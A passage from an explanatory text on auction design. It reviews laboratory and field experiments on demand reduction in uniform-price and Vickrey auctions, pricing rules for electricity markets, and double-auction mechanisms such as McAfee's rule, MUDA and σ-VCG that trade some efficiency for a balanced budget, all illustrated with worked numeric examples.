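Under the uniform price, people offered $11 to $12 less for a second card than under Vickrey rules, as the theory predicts. The two bidders therefore won one card each more often. Across all 164 auctions, including those for the $3 cards, this happened 65.2% of the time under the uniform price and 41.5% of the time under Vickrey rules. For the $3 cards alone, the differences in bids were small enough to be due to chance. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that people bid more strategically when more money is at stake.

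Splitting two cards between two people is wasteful if one person values each card more than the other values either. List and Lucking-Reiley could not check whether this was the case because they did not know how much the bidders valued the cards.

Bidding one's true value for a first card is best under both rules, yet people bid $10 to $13 more for it under the uniform price. They may have bid too much under the uniform price, too little under Vickrey rules, or both. The higher first bids roughly made up for the lower second bids, so revenue did not differ significantly between the two rules.

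A follow-up field experiment by Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Lucking-Reiley varied the number of bidders. Engelmann and Grimm (2007) note in *Bidding Behavior in Multi–Unit Auctions* that with three or five bidders, the puzzling difference in first bids disappeared. Bidders still reduced their demand for a second card, but by less. This fits the theory, since a bidder's own second bid is less likely to set the price when there are more rivals.

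David Porter and Roumen Vragov repeated the two-bidder experiment in a laboratory, where they could assign the values. Ahlberg (2012), in *Multi-unit common value auctions*, reports that 68% of second-unit bids were below value in the uniform-price auctions, compared with 30% in the Vickrey auctions.

### One student against several computers

Laboratory experimenters assign each participant a value for a unit and pay cash based on that value. A student who is assigned a value of $5 and buys a unit for $3 earns $2. Because the experimenters know each participant's value, they can see how far each bid is from it.

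In Kagel and Levin's *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions* (1999), each student bid for two units against three or five computers. The student valued both units equally, at a random amount between $0 and $7.50. Each computer wanted one unit and bid its true value. In a uniform-price auction, the student's best strategy is to bid the true value for one unit and zero for the other. Bidding the true value for both would cost a third of possible earnings.

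With sealed bids, 61% of the second-unit bids in the last 12 auctions were more than 5 cents below value, but only about 20% were zero. Of the 44 students, 8 came close to the best strategy, 6 bid roughly honestly for both units, and 15 reduced their demand only partly. The other 15 regularly bid more than the first unit was worth to them, although the instructions warned that they could only lose by doing so.

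The students did much better when the price rose on a screen and they could see each computer drop out. They won both units in only 1.7% of these auctions, compared with 15.3% with sealed bids. Suppose a student values each unit at $6, and the second-last computer drops out at $3. Giving up one unit at that moment ends the auction and earns the student $3 for certain. Staying in for both earns $3 on average if the last computer drops out below $6, and nothing otherwise.

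Two further experiments helped explain the improvement. A rising price made no difference if the screen didn't show when the computers dropped out. Telling students the second-highest computer's value before a sealed-bid auction helped only after Kagel and Levin made the number hard to overlook, and even then it helped less than a rising price with visible dropouts. Students seem to have needed both the information and repeated practice in deciding whether to stay in.

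Kagel and Levin also tested Ausubel's version of the Vickrey auction, in which bidders clinch units one at a time as the price rises. Only 21% of the second-unit bids they could observe were more than 5 cents below value. Here 85% of students earned within 5% of the maximum, compared with 14% in the sealed-bid uniform-price auction. The table shows average revenue and efficiency (the value of the units to their buyers as a share of the highest possible value).

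| Auction | Revenue, 3 computers | Efficiency, 3 computers | Revenue, 5 computers | Efficiency, 5 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, sealed bids | $7.05 | 96.8% | $9.44 | 98.2% |
| Uniform price, rising price | $5.99 | 97.4% | $9.13 | 98.3% |
| Vickrey, rising price | $6.77 | 98.6% | $9.21 | 99.9% |

In theory, the Vickrey auction should raise more than either uniform-price auction here. It raised more than the one with a rising price, but the sealed-bid uniform-price auction raised the most, largely because some students kept overbidding. Without them, its revenue falls to $6.60 and $6.68 in the two sessions with three computers, and to $9.10 with five, slightly below the Vickrey revenue. Kagel and Levin give these figures for readers who think such persistent overbidders are unlikely outside the laboratory, but say they don't share that view. A conference participant told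 them that the overbidding reminded him of at least one bidder in the real spectrum auctions.

Students came closer to the best strategy with practice. In one group of 12 who returned for a second session of sealed-bid uniform-price auctions, only one was earning within 5% of the maximum at the end of the first session, but eight were by the end of the second. Kagel and Levin had tried not to invite back the worst overbidders. Most of the group's improvement followed a switch from five computer bidders to three, which made demand reduction more profitable.

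### Two people and five kinds of auction

Computers that always bid their true values can't cooperate with a student or be provoked. Engelmann and Grimm had pairs of students bid against each other in ten auctions. Each auction again had two units for sale, and each student valued both units equally. Engelmann and Grimm tested five auction formats in Berlin and Zürich, with nine or ten pairs per format.

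The revenue column compares what the seller received with the theoretical prediction. For the uniform-price auctions, the prediction assumes honest bids.

| Auction | Revenue as a share of prediction | Efficiency, all ten rounds | Efficiency, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, rising price | 69% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| Vickrey, rising price | 85% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Vickrey, sealed bids | 96% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
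| Uniform price, sealed bids | 107% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Pay-as-bid, sealed bids | 111% | 96.5% | 97.8% |

All three sealed-bid auctions raised more revenue than both rising-price auctions, whatever the pricing rule. With so few pairs, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the difference between the two uniform-price auctions is statistically significant.

A rising-price auction makes it easier for bidders to split the units at a low price. One bidder can drop out on one unit at a price of zero, and the other can see this and do the same. Three pairs of students did so in almost every round, and each student got a unit for almost nothing. With sealed bids, only one student ever bid zero for a second unit. But students who had already played the rising-price version also tried to split the units under sealed bids, and the seller's revenue fell from 107% of the predicted amount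 to 71%.

Some students tried the same thing in the rising-price Vickrey auction, but a rival has no reason to cooperate there because giving up one unit doesn't lower the price of the other. Those students stopped trying after a few rounds, and in the last five rounds the auction achieved almost all the possible value.

In pay-as-bid auctions, bidders who value both units equally should make two identical bids, but in nearly half of the cases the bids differed by at least 40% of the predicted bid. Engelmann and Grimm think that students enjoyed winning something and paid extra to be sure of one unit. They rejected risk aversion as an explanation because it would have raised both bids above the prediction, and the second bids were not higher. The result weakens the theoretical case for pay-as-bid, which depends partly on bidders treating equally valuable units alike, although efficiency in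 these auctions was still high.

### A unit worth the same to everyone

Ahlberg dropped the assumption of private values. He had 152 engineering students in Stockholm bid for two units, each worth the sum of two dice. Each bidder saw only one of the dice, and two, three or four students competed in each auction. The two units together were worth 14 on average.

| Bidders | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price | Vickrey |
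|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.70 | 11.70 | 9.49 |
| 3 | 13.41 | 12.89 | 11.65 |
| 4 | 14.12 | 14.69 | 14.59 |

With two or three bidders, the Vickrey auction raised significantly less revenue than the other two formats, but with four, revenue did not differ significantly between formats. Ahlberg suspects that students found the Vickrey rule too complicated.

The pricing rule alone could also explain much of the revenue gap with the uniform-price auction. When two bidders win one unit each, both pay the higher of the two losing bids in a uniform-price auction. In a Vickrey auction, each pays the other's losing bid, so the same bids raise less money unless the two losing bids are equal. People would have to bid more to make up the difference, and they don't seem to have done so. About 70% of second-unit bids were below the unit's expected value under both rules.

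With two bidders, the zero-price outcome is possible in theory, but very few students bid zero for a second unit in any format.

A unit with the same value for everyone exposes bidders to the winner's curse. Someone who sees a 4 on one die expects the unit to be worth 7.50, but if that person wins because a rival saw a lower number on the other die, it is worth only 6 on average. When the winner had seen the higher number, the price exceeded the unit's value in 31% of cases under the uniform price, 28% under pay-as-bid and 23% under Vickrey, though these differences may be due to chance. About 11% of students went bankrupt in the pay-as-bid auctions, 4% in the uniform-price auctions and none in the Vickrey auctions.

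The proof that Vickrey auctions are truthful assumes that bidders know their own values. These students didn't know theirs, so the results don't test whether the auctions are truthful. A student who bid less than 7.50 after seeing a 4 may have been sensibly allowing for the winner's curse.

### Why people don't bid honestly under Vickrey rules

When people do know their values, the most common mistake in sealed-bid Vickrey auctions is to bid too much. In Engelmann and Grimm's experiment, 40% of the first-unit bids were within 1 of the student's value, on a scale from 0 to 100, and another 40% were more than 1 above it. Most of these overbids were small, and the average bid was less than 1 above value.

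Kagel and Levin (2006), in *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, compared three auction formats that all used Vickrey prices. The first used sealed bids. In the second, the price rose and bidders heard an announcement whenever someone dropped out or clinched a unit. The third was a silent version of the second, with no announcements until the end. Each auction had two or three units for sale and four students, who each wanted up to two units.

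In the sealed-bid auctions, between 17% and 29% of the winning bids on students' higher-valued units led to a loss. Efficiency ranged from 95% to 97%, compared with more than 98% in the auctions with announcements. Overbidding raised the sellers' revenue and cost the students about $1.50 per auction with two units for sale and $2.70 with three.

The students came closest to honest bidding in the auction with announcements, the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Honesty is a dominant strategy in the sealed-bid and silent auctions, but not when announcements let bidders react to each other.

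Kagel and Levin's explanation is that mistakes seldom cost students money in the sealed-bid auctions. Suppose a student who values a unit at $5 bids $6. If the price turns out to be $4, the student makes the same profit as with a $5 bid, and if it is $7, neither bid wins. The student loses money only when the price falls between $5 and $6. Engelmann and Grimm saw the same pattern in their sealed-bid uniform-price auctions, where only 11 of 72 cases of overbidding led to a loss, and only one student bid differently after losing money.

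With a rising price and announcements, a student who is still bidding at $5.50 for a unit worth $5 can see that winning it would mean a loss. Kagel and Levin tested this idea with 13 students and a single item. The price rose, nobody could see the others drop out, and the auction stopped when one bidder was left. Some students overbid at first but had almost stopped in the last 15 of 35 paid auctions. Announcements therefore seem to speed up learning, but students can learn without them if they always lose money when they win at a price above the item's value.

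Bidders in the silent Vickrey auctions made a different mistake. At first, 48% of their bids for the higher-valued unit were too low. An earlier experiment by Kagel, Scott Kinross and Levin, in which people bid against computers, suggests that the instructions were responsible. They ran two silent auctions with the same rules but explained them differently.

| Wording of the instructions | Bids too high by more than 25 cents | Bids too low by more than 25 cents |
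|---|---|---|
| As in a sealed-bid auction | 46.7% | 17.1% |
| In terms of "clinching" units | 18.8% | 33.8% |

The rising-price auction isn't always more efficient than sealed bids. Alejandro Manelli, Martin Sefton and Benjamin Wilner found no gain in efficiency when bidders had private values. Kagel and Levin suspect this is because that experiment had fewer auctions and allowed only six possible values, so small bidding errors rarely sent a unit to the wrong person.

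### Uniform prices in practice

The US Treasury's uniform-price auctions have far more units and bidders than the experiments above, which makes it harder for one bidder to move the price. But bidders in debt auctions may also talk to each other. Gautam Goswami, Thomas Noe and Michael Rebello ran a laboratory auction with 11 bidders and 100 units, in which everyone placed the same value on the good. According to Engelmann and Grimm, non-binding talk beforehand led bidders to reduce their demand under a uniform price, but moved their bidding towards the theoretical prediction under pay-as-bid.

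Low prices also occur in real auctions where bidders can watch each other. Engelmann and Grimm cite Paul Klemperer's comparison of European spectrum auctions, which raised 650 euros per person in Britain and 615 in Germany, but 100 in Austria and 20 in Switzerland. In Austria and Switzerland, bidders settled on how to divide the licences without much bidding.

Electricity generators can raise the price by offering less, as seller D did in the wheat market. England and Wales once bought electricity through uniform-price auctions, and Catherine Wolfram found that generators overstated the cost of their last units. List and Lucking-Reiley describe this as the seller's version of demand reduction.

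Many electricity markets now use locational marginal pricing, which sets a uniform price for each place on the network instead of one for the whole market. The price at each place is the cost of supplying one more unit there. Suppose plants in the north can supply any amount at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a city in the south needs 200 megawatt-hours. The line between them can carry only 100, so a southern plant supplies the other 100 at a cost of $50 per megawatt-hour. The price is then $20 in the north and $50 in the south. The city pays $10,000, the northern plants receive $2,000, the southern plant receives $5,000, and the network operator keeps $3,000.

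If generators take these prices as given, they do best by reporting their true costs, but in practice they can often affect the price. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, cite evidence that strategic bidding has raised payments substantially, and note that a generator may gain by inflating its bid or withholding capacity. The method also relies on smoothly rising costs and simple network limits, so it may not suit power stations with high start-up costs or the physics of alternating current.

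### Could VCG replace them?

Several researchers have proposed VCG payments for electricity because they make honest reporting the best strategy even for a generator that can move the price. But these payments can become very expensive when costs are uneven.

Suppose a city needs 200 megawatt-hours. Two small plants can each supply 100 at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a large plant can supply 200 at $50. The small plants should supply all of it, at a cost of $4,000.

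| | Large plant can run at any level | Large plant must run fully or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if one small plant is missing | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| VCG payment to each small plant | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Total under VCG | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Total at a uniform price of $50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In the right-hand column, the city pays $16,000 for electricity that the large plant would have supplied for $10,000. The licences that sold for nothing show the same problem for a seller. Losing plants could also collude to win. If the small plants' true costs were $6,000 each, the large plant should supply the city. But if both small plants claimed a cost of $2,000, they would win and receive $8,000 each, gaining $2,000 each. Karaca and Kamgarpour consider such collusion a particular danger in electricity markets because the same companies trade with each other day after day.

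Karaca (2020) proves in *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* that VCG avoids these problems if each generator's bid rises at an increasing rate and the market's constraints have a structure called a polymatroid. Power networks generally don't have this structure. The Swiss market for reserve power, for instance, must buy enough standby capacity to keep the probability of a shortage below 0.2%, a more complicated requirement than buying a fixed quantity.

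A core-selecting rule would limit the total payment in the example to $10,000, the large plant's offer. This would save the city money but give the small plants a reason to overstate their costs. If each small plant received $5,000, it could gain almost $3,000 by doing so. Karaca and Kamgarpour choose core payments that keep this incentive as small as possible.

Karaca and Kamgarpour also prove that locational marginal pricing is itself core-selecting wherever it works. It therefore protects against collusion among losing generators and against generators that bid under several names, but a winning generator can still gain by withholding capacity. More general core-selecting rules can handle start-up costs and complicated network limits, and they don't run a deficit when buyers bid as well as sellers. But they may pay different generators different prices for the same electricity, which Karaca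 and Kamgarpour acknowledge would be a big change for some existing markets.

VCG remains rare. Ahlberg wrote in 2012 that nobody used the Vickrey auction for several units in practice, supposedly because it was too complicated. Facebook's advertising auction was an exception by 2014, charging each advertiser for the value that its ad took away from the other advertisers. Part of the US incentive auction was another exception.

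## Mechanisms that give up a little to balance the budget

Vickrey was tempted to modify his scheme to make it cost less, but concluded that every change he could think of either relied on outside information about the clearing price or gave traders a reason to misreport. He called the analysis of such variations "extremely difficult". Loertscher and Mezzetti (2021) quote this passage in *A dominant strategy double clock auction with estimation-based tâtonnement* and offer their own auction as a possible solution. Their auction is one of several mechanisms that avoid a deficit by giving up some worthwhile trades, since no voluntary mechanism can be both efficient and free of deficits. Most of these mechanisms take their prices from people who don't trade, or who trade in another part of the market.

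### McAfee's double auction

McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, solved the problem for traders who each buy or sell one unit. His rule works as follows:

1. Rank the values from highest to lowest and the costs from lowest to highest, and count the efficient trades. Call this number k.
2. Average the value and the cost of the next pair, the first pair that should not trade.
3. If this average is no lower than the kth cost and no higher than the kth value, all k pairs trade at that price.
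4. Otherwise, cancel the kth trade. The other k − 1 buyers pay the kth value, and the other k − 1 sellers receive the kth cost.

Suppose again that each of the fourteen values and costs in the wheat market belongs to a separate person. Five trades are efficient, and the sixth pair has a value of 11 and a cost of 12. The average of those two numbers, 11.50, lies between the fifth pair's cost of 10 and value of 14, so all five pairs trade at 11.50 and the budget balances.

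Now suppose the two highest costs are 20 and 22 instead of 12 and 16. The sixth pair's average is 15.50, which is more than the fifth buyer would pay. The rule cancels the fifth trade, so four buyers pay 14 each and four sellers receive 10 each. The market-maker keeps 16, and the gains from trade fall from 49 to 45.

The rule loses at most one trade, the least valuable of the k efficient ones. The loss is therefore at most 1/k of the possible gains, whatever the values and costs are. According to Loertscher and Mezzetti, the average share lost falls in proportion to 1/n² as the number of traders n grows, as it does in a uniform-price market.

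Honest reporting is a dominant strategy because nobody who trades sets the price. When the average works as the price, it comes from the sixth pair. Otherwise, the prices come from the fifth pair, who then don't trade. In the second example, the buyer who values a unit at 14 could get one by claiming 16, but the fifth-highest value would then be 15, so this buyer would pay 15 for a unit worth 14 to them.

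McAfee also described an open version with two prices, a rising one for buyers and a falling one for sellers. When equal numbers of buyers and sellers remain, the auctioneer announces the midpoint of the two prices and moves both towards it. Otherwise, only the larger side's price moves, until someone leaves. Suppose the prices start at 0 and 24 in the first example.

| Buyers' price | Sellers' price | Who leaves | Buyers and sellers left |
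|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | the seller with a cost of 16 | 7 and 6 |
| 9 | 16 | the buyer with a value of 9 | 6 and 6 |
| 11 | 14 | the buyer with a value of 11 | 5 and 6 |
| 11 | 12 | the seller with a cost of 12 | 5 and 5 |
| 11.50 | 11.50 | nobody | 5 and 5 |

In the second example, the buyer with a value of 14 leaves when the buyers' price is 14 and the sellers' price is 17. The buyers' price then stays at 14 while the sellers' price keeps falling, until the seller with a cost of 10 leaves. The open version gives the same results as the sealed one, and the winners never reveal how much their units are worth to them.

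### Who keeps the difference

Traders may not receive the gains that McAfee's rule preserves. Suppose nine buyers value a unit at 20 and a tenth values it at 19, while nine sellers have no costs and a tenth has a cost of 1. There is no eleventh pair whose value and cost could be averaged to set a price, so the rule cancels the tenth trade. The nine remaining buyers each pay 19 and the nine remaining sellers each receive 1. The trades create gains of 180 out of a possible 198, but the market-maker keeps 162 of them.

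This example is adapted from *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016), which notes that a government might welcome the revenue, but traders on a stock exchange might move to another exchange. Its alternative mechanism uses a single price and leaves nothing for the market-maker. That price is the highest clearing price, which is the lower of the (k + 1)th cost and the kth value.

In the first wheat example, that price is 12, and all five pairs trade. With costs of 20 and 22, it is 14, which is the fifth buyer's value. That buyer is left out, because a buyer whose own bid set the price they paid would have a reason to bid lower. This leaves five sellers for four buyers, so a lottery excludes one seller. The gains average 42, compared with 45 under McAfee's rule, because the lottery sometimes excludes a low-cost seller. But the traders keep all 42, whereas under McAfee's rule they would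 keep 29.

The lottery is necessary because if the cheapest sellers went first, the seller with a cost of 10 would report a lower cost to get the chance to sell at 14. Under the lottery, a seller's chance of selling doesn't depend on the cost they report, as long as it keeps them among the five cheapest.

Some markets need an even simpler rule that always cancels the last trade, without trying the average first. Babaioff and Nisan (2004), in *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain*, study linked markets that each hold their own auction. In their example, three people would each pick one lemon, for $3, $6 and $7, three would each squeeze one, for $1, $3 and $6, and three would each buy a glass of lemonade, for up to $12, $11 and $7. It is efficient to make two glasses, which gives total gains of $10. Under VCG, the two pickers who trade receive $7 each, the two squeezers receive $5 each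 and the two drinkers pay $9 each, so the organiser loses $3 a glass.

McAfee's rule turned out not to fit this system, apparently because it can lead linked markets to choose different quantities, as in the lemonade example. Each market works with the demand or supply that the rest of the chain passes on to it. In the lemonade market, glasses cost $4, $9 and $13 to supply. The average for the third glass is $10, which the second drinker would accept and which covers the cost of the second glass, so this market would sell two glasses. In the lemon market, demand is at $11, $8 and $1. The average for the third lemon is $4, which is too low for the second picker, so this market would supply only one lemon. If every market always cancels its last trade, they all settle on one. The drinker then pays $11, the picker receives $6 and the squeezer $3, leaving a surplus of $2 and gains of $8.

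Always cancelling a trade is wasteful, so Babaioff and Nisan also propose choosing at random between this rule and VCG, with the rule's surplus covering VCG's deficit on average. In the wheat market with one-unit traders, VCG loses 5, and cancelling the fifth trade earns 16. If these were the typical amounts, the market-maker could cancel the trade with probability 5/21, or about 24%, and the average loss of gains from trade would be about 1 instead of 4. The market-maker has to fix the probability before seeing the bids, so it needs to know how values and costs are distributed.

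### A fixed fee on every trade

Tatur keeps VCG for one-unit traders and adds a fixed fee for each trade. A buyer and a seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by more than the fee. Each buyer pays the lowest value at which they would still have won a unit, fee included, and each seller receives the highest cost at which they would still have made a sale.

With a fee of 2 in the first wheat example, a buyer's value must be above the next buyer's value of 11 and at least the fifth seller's cost plus the fee, 10 + 2, so each buyer pays 12. A seller's cost must be below the next seller's cost of 12 and no more than the fifth buyer's value minus the fee, 14 − 2, so each seller receives 12. The budget balances because buyers pay exactly what sellers receive.

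| Fee | Trades | Buyers pay | Sellers receive | Market-maker's result | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 | 12 | −5 | 49 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 12 | −5 | 49 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 49 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 45 |

A fee of 2 would also balance the budget in the second example, where the two highest costs are 20 and 22. All five pairs would trade at 12, while only four would trade under McAfee's rule. But the fee has to be set in advance. A fee larger than the gain from the last trade prevents that trade, and the market-maker may run a deficit if the fee is less than half that gain.

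In a large market, the fee that balances the budget on average is roughly the average gap between neighbouring values and costs near the clearing price. With n buyers and n sellers, and values and costs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, this fee is about 1/(2n) and reduces the gains from trade by about 1/(16n) on average. With 100 traders on each side, the fee is about 0.005, and the average loss is about 0.0006 out of average gains of 24.88.

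Tatur's formulas imply that if a subsidy covered half of the original deficit, the fee could be halved and the waste would fall to a quarter, because the lost trades would be both fewer and less valuable. He proves that in large markets no mechanism that avoids a deficit on average wastes less than his, even among those where honesty is the best strategy only on average.

The formulas also work fairly well in small markets. In Tatur's example with two buyers for every seller, they predict that the best deficit-free mechanism for two sellers and four buyers would lose $1.50, or 2.3% of the possible gains. The actual figure is about $1.30, or 2.0%.

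The fee has two weaknesses. The market-maker must know the distributions of values and costs to choose it, and the budget balances only on average. The market-maker could rearrange the payments so that the budget balances every time, but honesty would then be best only on average. Tatur also mentions a version by Yoon in which traders pay a fee to enter a VCG market, whether or not they trade. Yoon's simulations suggest that this version wastes more than McAfee's rule in large markets.

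### Why traders with several units are harder to handle

With the actual six traders, McAfee's rule is no longer truthful. The sixth value, 11, is B's bid for a second unit, so B helps set the price it pays for its first. If B reports 9 instead, the average falls to 10.50. The fifth pair would still trade at that price, so B pays 10.50 instead of 11.50. Similarly, E can claim that its second unit costs 16 instead of 12, which raises the average to 13.50 and gets E 2 more for its first unit.

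The fallback has the same flaw. If E's and F's second units cost 20 and 22, the rule cancels A's third purchase and D's third sale, and A pays its third value, 14, for each of its first two units. A could report just over 11 for the third unit, which it will not get anyway, and save almost 6 in total.

Loertscher and Mezzetti write that many natural-looking extensions of McAfee's rule fail. Rules that count how many traders have left, or that cancel the least valuable trades, either give traders a reason to misreport or don't ensure that the market becomes efficient as it grows. A workable rule has to prevent a trader's bids on any unit from affecting the prices that trader faces.

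### Prices from the other half of the market

Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2018), in *MUDA*, do this by splitting the market. They assume only that marginal values fall and marginal costs rise, as in the wheat market. Their multi-unit double auction works as follows:

1. Send each trader to one of two halves by tossing a coin.
2. Find a clearing price for each half.
3. Let each half trade at the other half's price.
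4. If buyers and sellers in a half want different quantities, give the side that wants less everything it asks for, and ration the other side.

There are two ways to ration. In the lottery version, traders on the longer side line up in random order, and each trades as much as they want until nothing is left. In the Vickrey version, the most valuable units on that side go first, and each trader pays a fee equal to the profit the others lose because of that trader.

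Suppose the coin sends A, D and F to one half of the wheat market and B, C and E to the other. The first half would clear at prices from 8 to 10, and the second at prices from 12 to 15. If the market-maker sets each half's price at the midpoint of the other half's range, the first half trades at 13.50 and the second at 9.

| | A, D and F, at 13.50 | B, C and E, at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets everything they ask for | A, who buys three units | E, who sells one unit |
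| Who is rationed | D offers three units, F one | B and C both want a unit |
| Gains with the lottery | 30 if D goes first, 32 if F does | 12 if B goes first, 9 if C does |
| Gains with the Vickrey version | 32 | 12 |
| Fees in the Vickrey version | F pays 3.50 | B pays 6 |

F's fee is the profit D would have made on its third unit, which costs 10 and would have sold for 13.50. B's fee is the profit C would have made by buying E's unit for 9. The lottery version gains 41.50 on average, and the traders keep all of it. The Vickrey version gains 44, but the traders keep only 34.50. Both fall short of 49 because the two halves have different prices, so one half turns away buyers while the other turns away sellers.

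A market-maker who doesn't want to keep the surplus could pick one trader at random beforehand, bar them from the market and give them the surplus afterwards. Segal-Halevi and colleagues advise against this because people with nothing to trade would turn up in the hope of being picked.

Both versions are truthful, never run a deficit and need no information about how values are distributed. As the number of efficient trades, k, grows, the share of the gains they lose shrinks towards zero, provided that no trader's size grows as well. It shrinks more slowly than under McAfee's rule. For one-unit traders, Segal-Halevi and colleagues had earlier found that the bound on the share lost by this kind of splitting shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√k, compared with 1/k for McAfee's rule. The constants in MUDA's proof are also so large that its guarantee is meaningful only in markets with many hundreds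 of trades.

Simulations are a better guide to smaller markets. Segal-Halevi and colleagues drew traders' values from a uniform distribution and varied the number of traders up to 1,000. With the lottery, the traders' gains rose from 74% to 92% of the possible total as the market grew. The Vickrey version achieved 90% to 99% of the possible gains, but the traders kept only 58% to 86%. The results were somewhat worse with values based on opening orders for 144 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange in 1990 and 1991, perhaps because some traders there were thousands of times larger than others.

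Size matters because traders may still lie to influence the quantity traded, even when the price is fixed. Suppose one seller and one buyer can trade up to ten units at a price set from outside. Segal-Halevi and colleagues show that no truthful rule that protects both from losses can guarantee more than about 34% of the possible gains.

### Prices from traders who drop out

Loertscher and Mezzetti keep all traders in one market and learn the price from those who leave it. Their double clock auction has a rising price for buyers and a falling price for sellers. Traders say how many units they want to trade at the current price, and may only reduce this number. A trader whose number reaches zero cannot return, and the auctioneer has then seen that trader's whole schedule.

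The auctioneer uses these schedules to estimate total demand and supply, and moves the two prices towards the price at which the estimates are equal. Each time another trader drops out, the auctioneer updates the estimates. When the two prices meet, that price becomes the reserve price. The side with the smaller total quantity trades all of it at the reserve price. The other side takes part in an Ausubel auction that starts from the reserve price, in which bidders clinch units one at a time.

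The estimates have to allow for the number of units each trader wants. Suppose every buyer has two values, drawn independently from the same distribution. A buyer drops out only when both values are below the price, so if a quarter of the buyers have left, about half of all values are below it. An auctioneer who counted only the remaining buyers would overestimate demand.

Sincere bidding is a dominant strategy because the reserve price depends only on people who can no longer trade. Someone who drops out to influence the price gives up all their trades. The mechanism never runs a deficit, since buyers pay at least the reserve price and sellers receive at most that price. The units that trade are always the most valuable to buyers and the cheapest to supply. MUDA doesn't guarantee this.

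In the wheat market, though, the auctioneer would learn nothing, because even C, whose highest value is 15, and F, whose lowest cost is 8, would stay in until the prices met. The reserve price would therefore be the auctioneer's initial guess. Any guess between 10 and 14 would still lead to all five efficient trades.

Suppose the guess is 12.50. Buyers want five units and sellers offer six, so the sellers compete. D clinches two sales and E clinches one at 12.50. When the price falls to 12, E withdraws its second unit, and D and F clinch one sale each. Buyers pay 62.50, sellers receive 61.50 and the market-maker keeps 1. If the guess were 14.50, buyers would want only four units, and the gains would be 45.

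Loertscher and Mezzetti prove that as the market grows, the share of gains lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This is slower than under McAfee's rule, where the quantities that buyers and sellers want never differ by more than one unit. Their result also requires that the traders who leave tell the auctioneer something about those who stay. It could fail if, say, some buyers always had the highest possible value for a first unit and unpredictable values for the rest.

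Splitting the market doesn't depend on anyone dropping out, but it prevents good trades between buyers and sellers placed in different groups. Suppose two buyers and two sellers want to trade one unit each, with all values and costs between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average gain is 0.40 if they trade efficiently. If the market-maker splits them into two pairs, the average gain can't exceed 0.33. Making only the single best trade among all four would gain 0.37. In Loertscher and Mezzetti's simulations, the double clock auction did better than splitting when there were few traders and each wanted few units. Its advantage shrank as traders wanted more units, and splitting eventually did better when the distributions were lopsided.

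### A tax that grows with the square of the quantity

The mechanisms so far balance the budget by leaving some units out of the market. Andreyanov and Sadzik (2021), in *Robust Mechanism Design of Exchange*, instead scale down everyone's trade a little. Their mechanism, σ-VCG, keeps VCG's separate payments for each trader and adds a tax of

tax = σ ÷ 2 × (quantity traded)²

where σ (sigma) is a number the market-maker chooses. It picks the trades that would be efficient if this tax were a real cost, calculates VCG payments for those trades and then collects the tax. Since each extra unit adds more tax than the last, large traders cut back most. These are also the traders whose VCG discounts cost the most.

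Suppose three traders can buy or sell any fraction of a tonne of wheat. Their marginal values are 15, 10 and 5 before trading, and fall by 1 for each tonne they buy or rise by 1 for each tonne they sell. It is efficient for the first to buy 5 tonnes from the third, while the second trades nothing.

| σ | Tonnes traded | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Deficit | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
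| 0 (plain VCG) | 5 | 43.75 | 56.25 | 12.50 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 31.94 | 34.72 | 2.78 | 22.22 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 18.75 |

When traders' values don't depend on each other's information, there is never a deficit if σ is at least

steepest slope of any trader's marginal values ÷ (N − 2)

where N is the number of traders and must be more than two. In the example, this is 1 ÷ (3 − 2) = 1. The market-maker doesn't have to know how values are distributed, but it does need to know how steep the schedules can be.

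If everyone's marginal values fall at the same rate, this tax makes each trader trade (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the efficient quantity. Three traders trade half as much as they should and lose a quarter of the gains from trade. Eleven trade 90% and lose 1%, and 101 trade 99% and lose 0.01%. Andreyanov and Sadzik prove that, with many traders, no other mechanism that is truthful, never runs a deficit and never makes anyone worse off for taking part can reduce the largest error in quantities by more than a constant factor.

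In this symmetric case, σ-VCG leads to the same trades and payments as a uniform-price market in which everyone bids strategically. The tax takes the place of demand reduction, and traders can report honestly instead of working out how much to hold back.

The two mechanisms differ more when traders learn from each other. Suppose half the traders care about an asset's future earnings and each knows a little about them, while the other half buy and sell because they need cash or have too much of it. A high price could mean that the first group has good news or that the second needs to buy. Traders can't tell which from a single price, so a uniform-price market may stay inefficient however large it becomes. Andreyanov and Sadzik let bids depend on what each of the other traders buys or sells, and their mechanism approaches efficiency as the market grows. Each trader does best by bidding honestly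 as long as the others do too.

Their main results are for goods that traders can buy and sell in any amount. For goods traded in whole units, the tax must also include a gap between the buying and selling prices.

### Balanced payments for packages

Another approach keeps the efficient trades and gives up truthfulness. Parkes, Kalagnanam and Eso (2001), in *Achieving Budget-Balance with Vickrey-Based Payment Schemes in Combinatorial Exchanges*, study exchanges where people buy and sell packages. Their market-maker always chooses the trades with the largest reported gains and divides those gains among the traders, with nobody getting more than their VCG profit. They give two reasons for not cancelling trades. Participants would complain if the market-maker turned down a trade that the bids showed to be worthwhile, and real traders don't know enough about each other to exploit every chance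 to gain by lying.

When the gains from trade are too small to pay every trader's VCG profit, the Threshold rule subtracts the same amount from each profit, stopping at zero, until the total equals the gains. This minimises the sum of the squared differences between the final profits and the VCG profits. In the wheat market, the VCG profits add up to 65 and the gains are 49, so each of the six traders gives up 16/6, or about 2.67.

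| Trader | VCG profit | Profit under the Threshold rule | Profit at a price of 11.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 18.33 | 16.50 |
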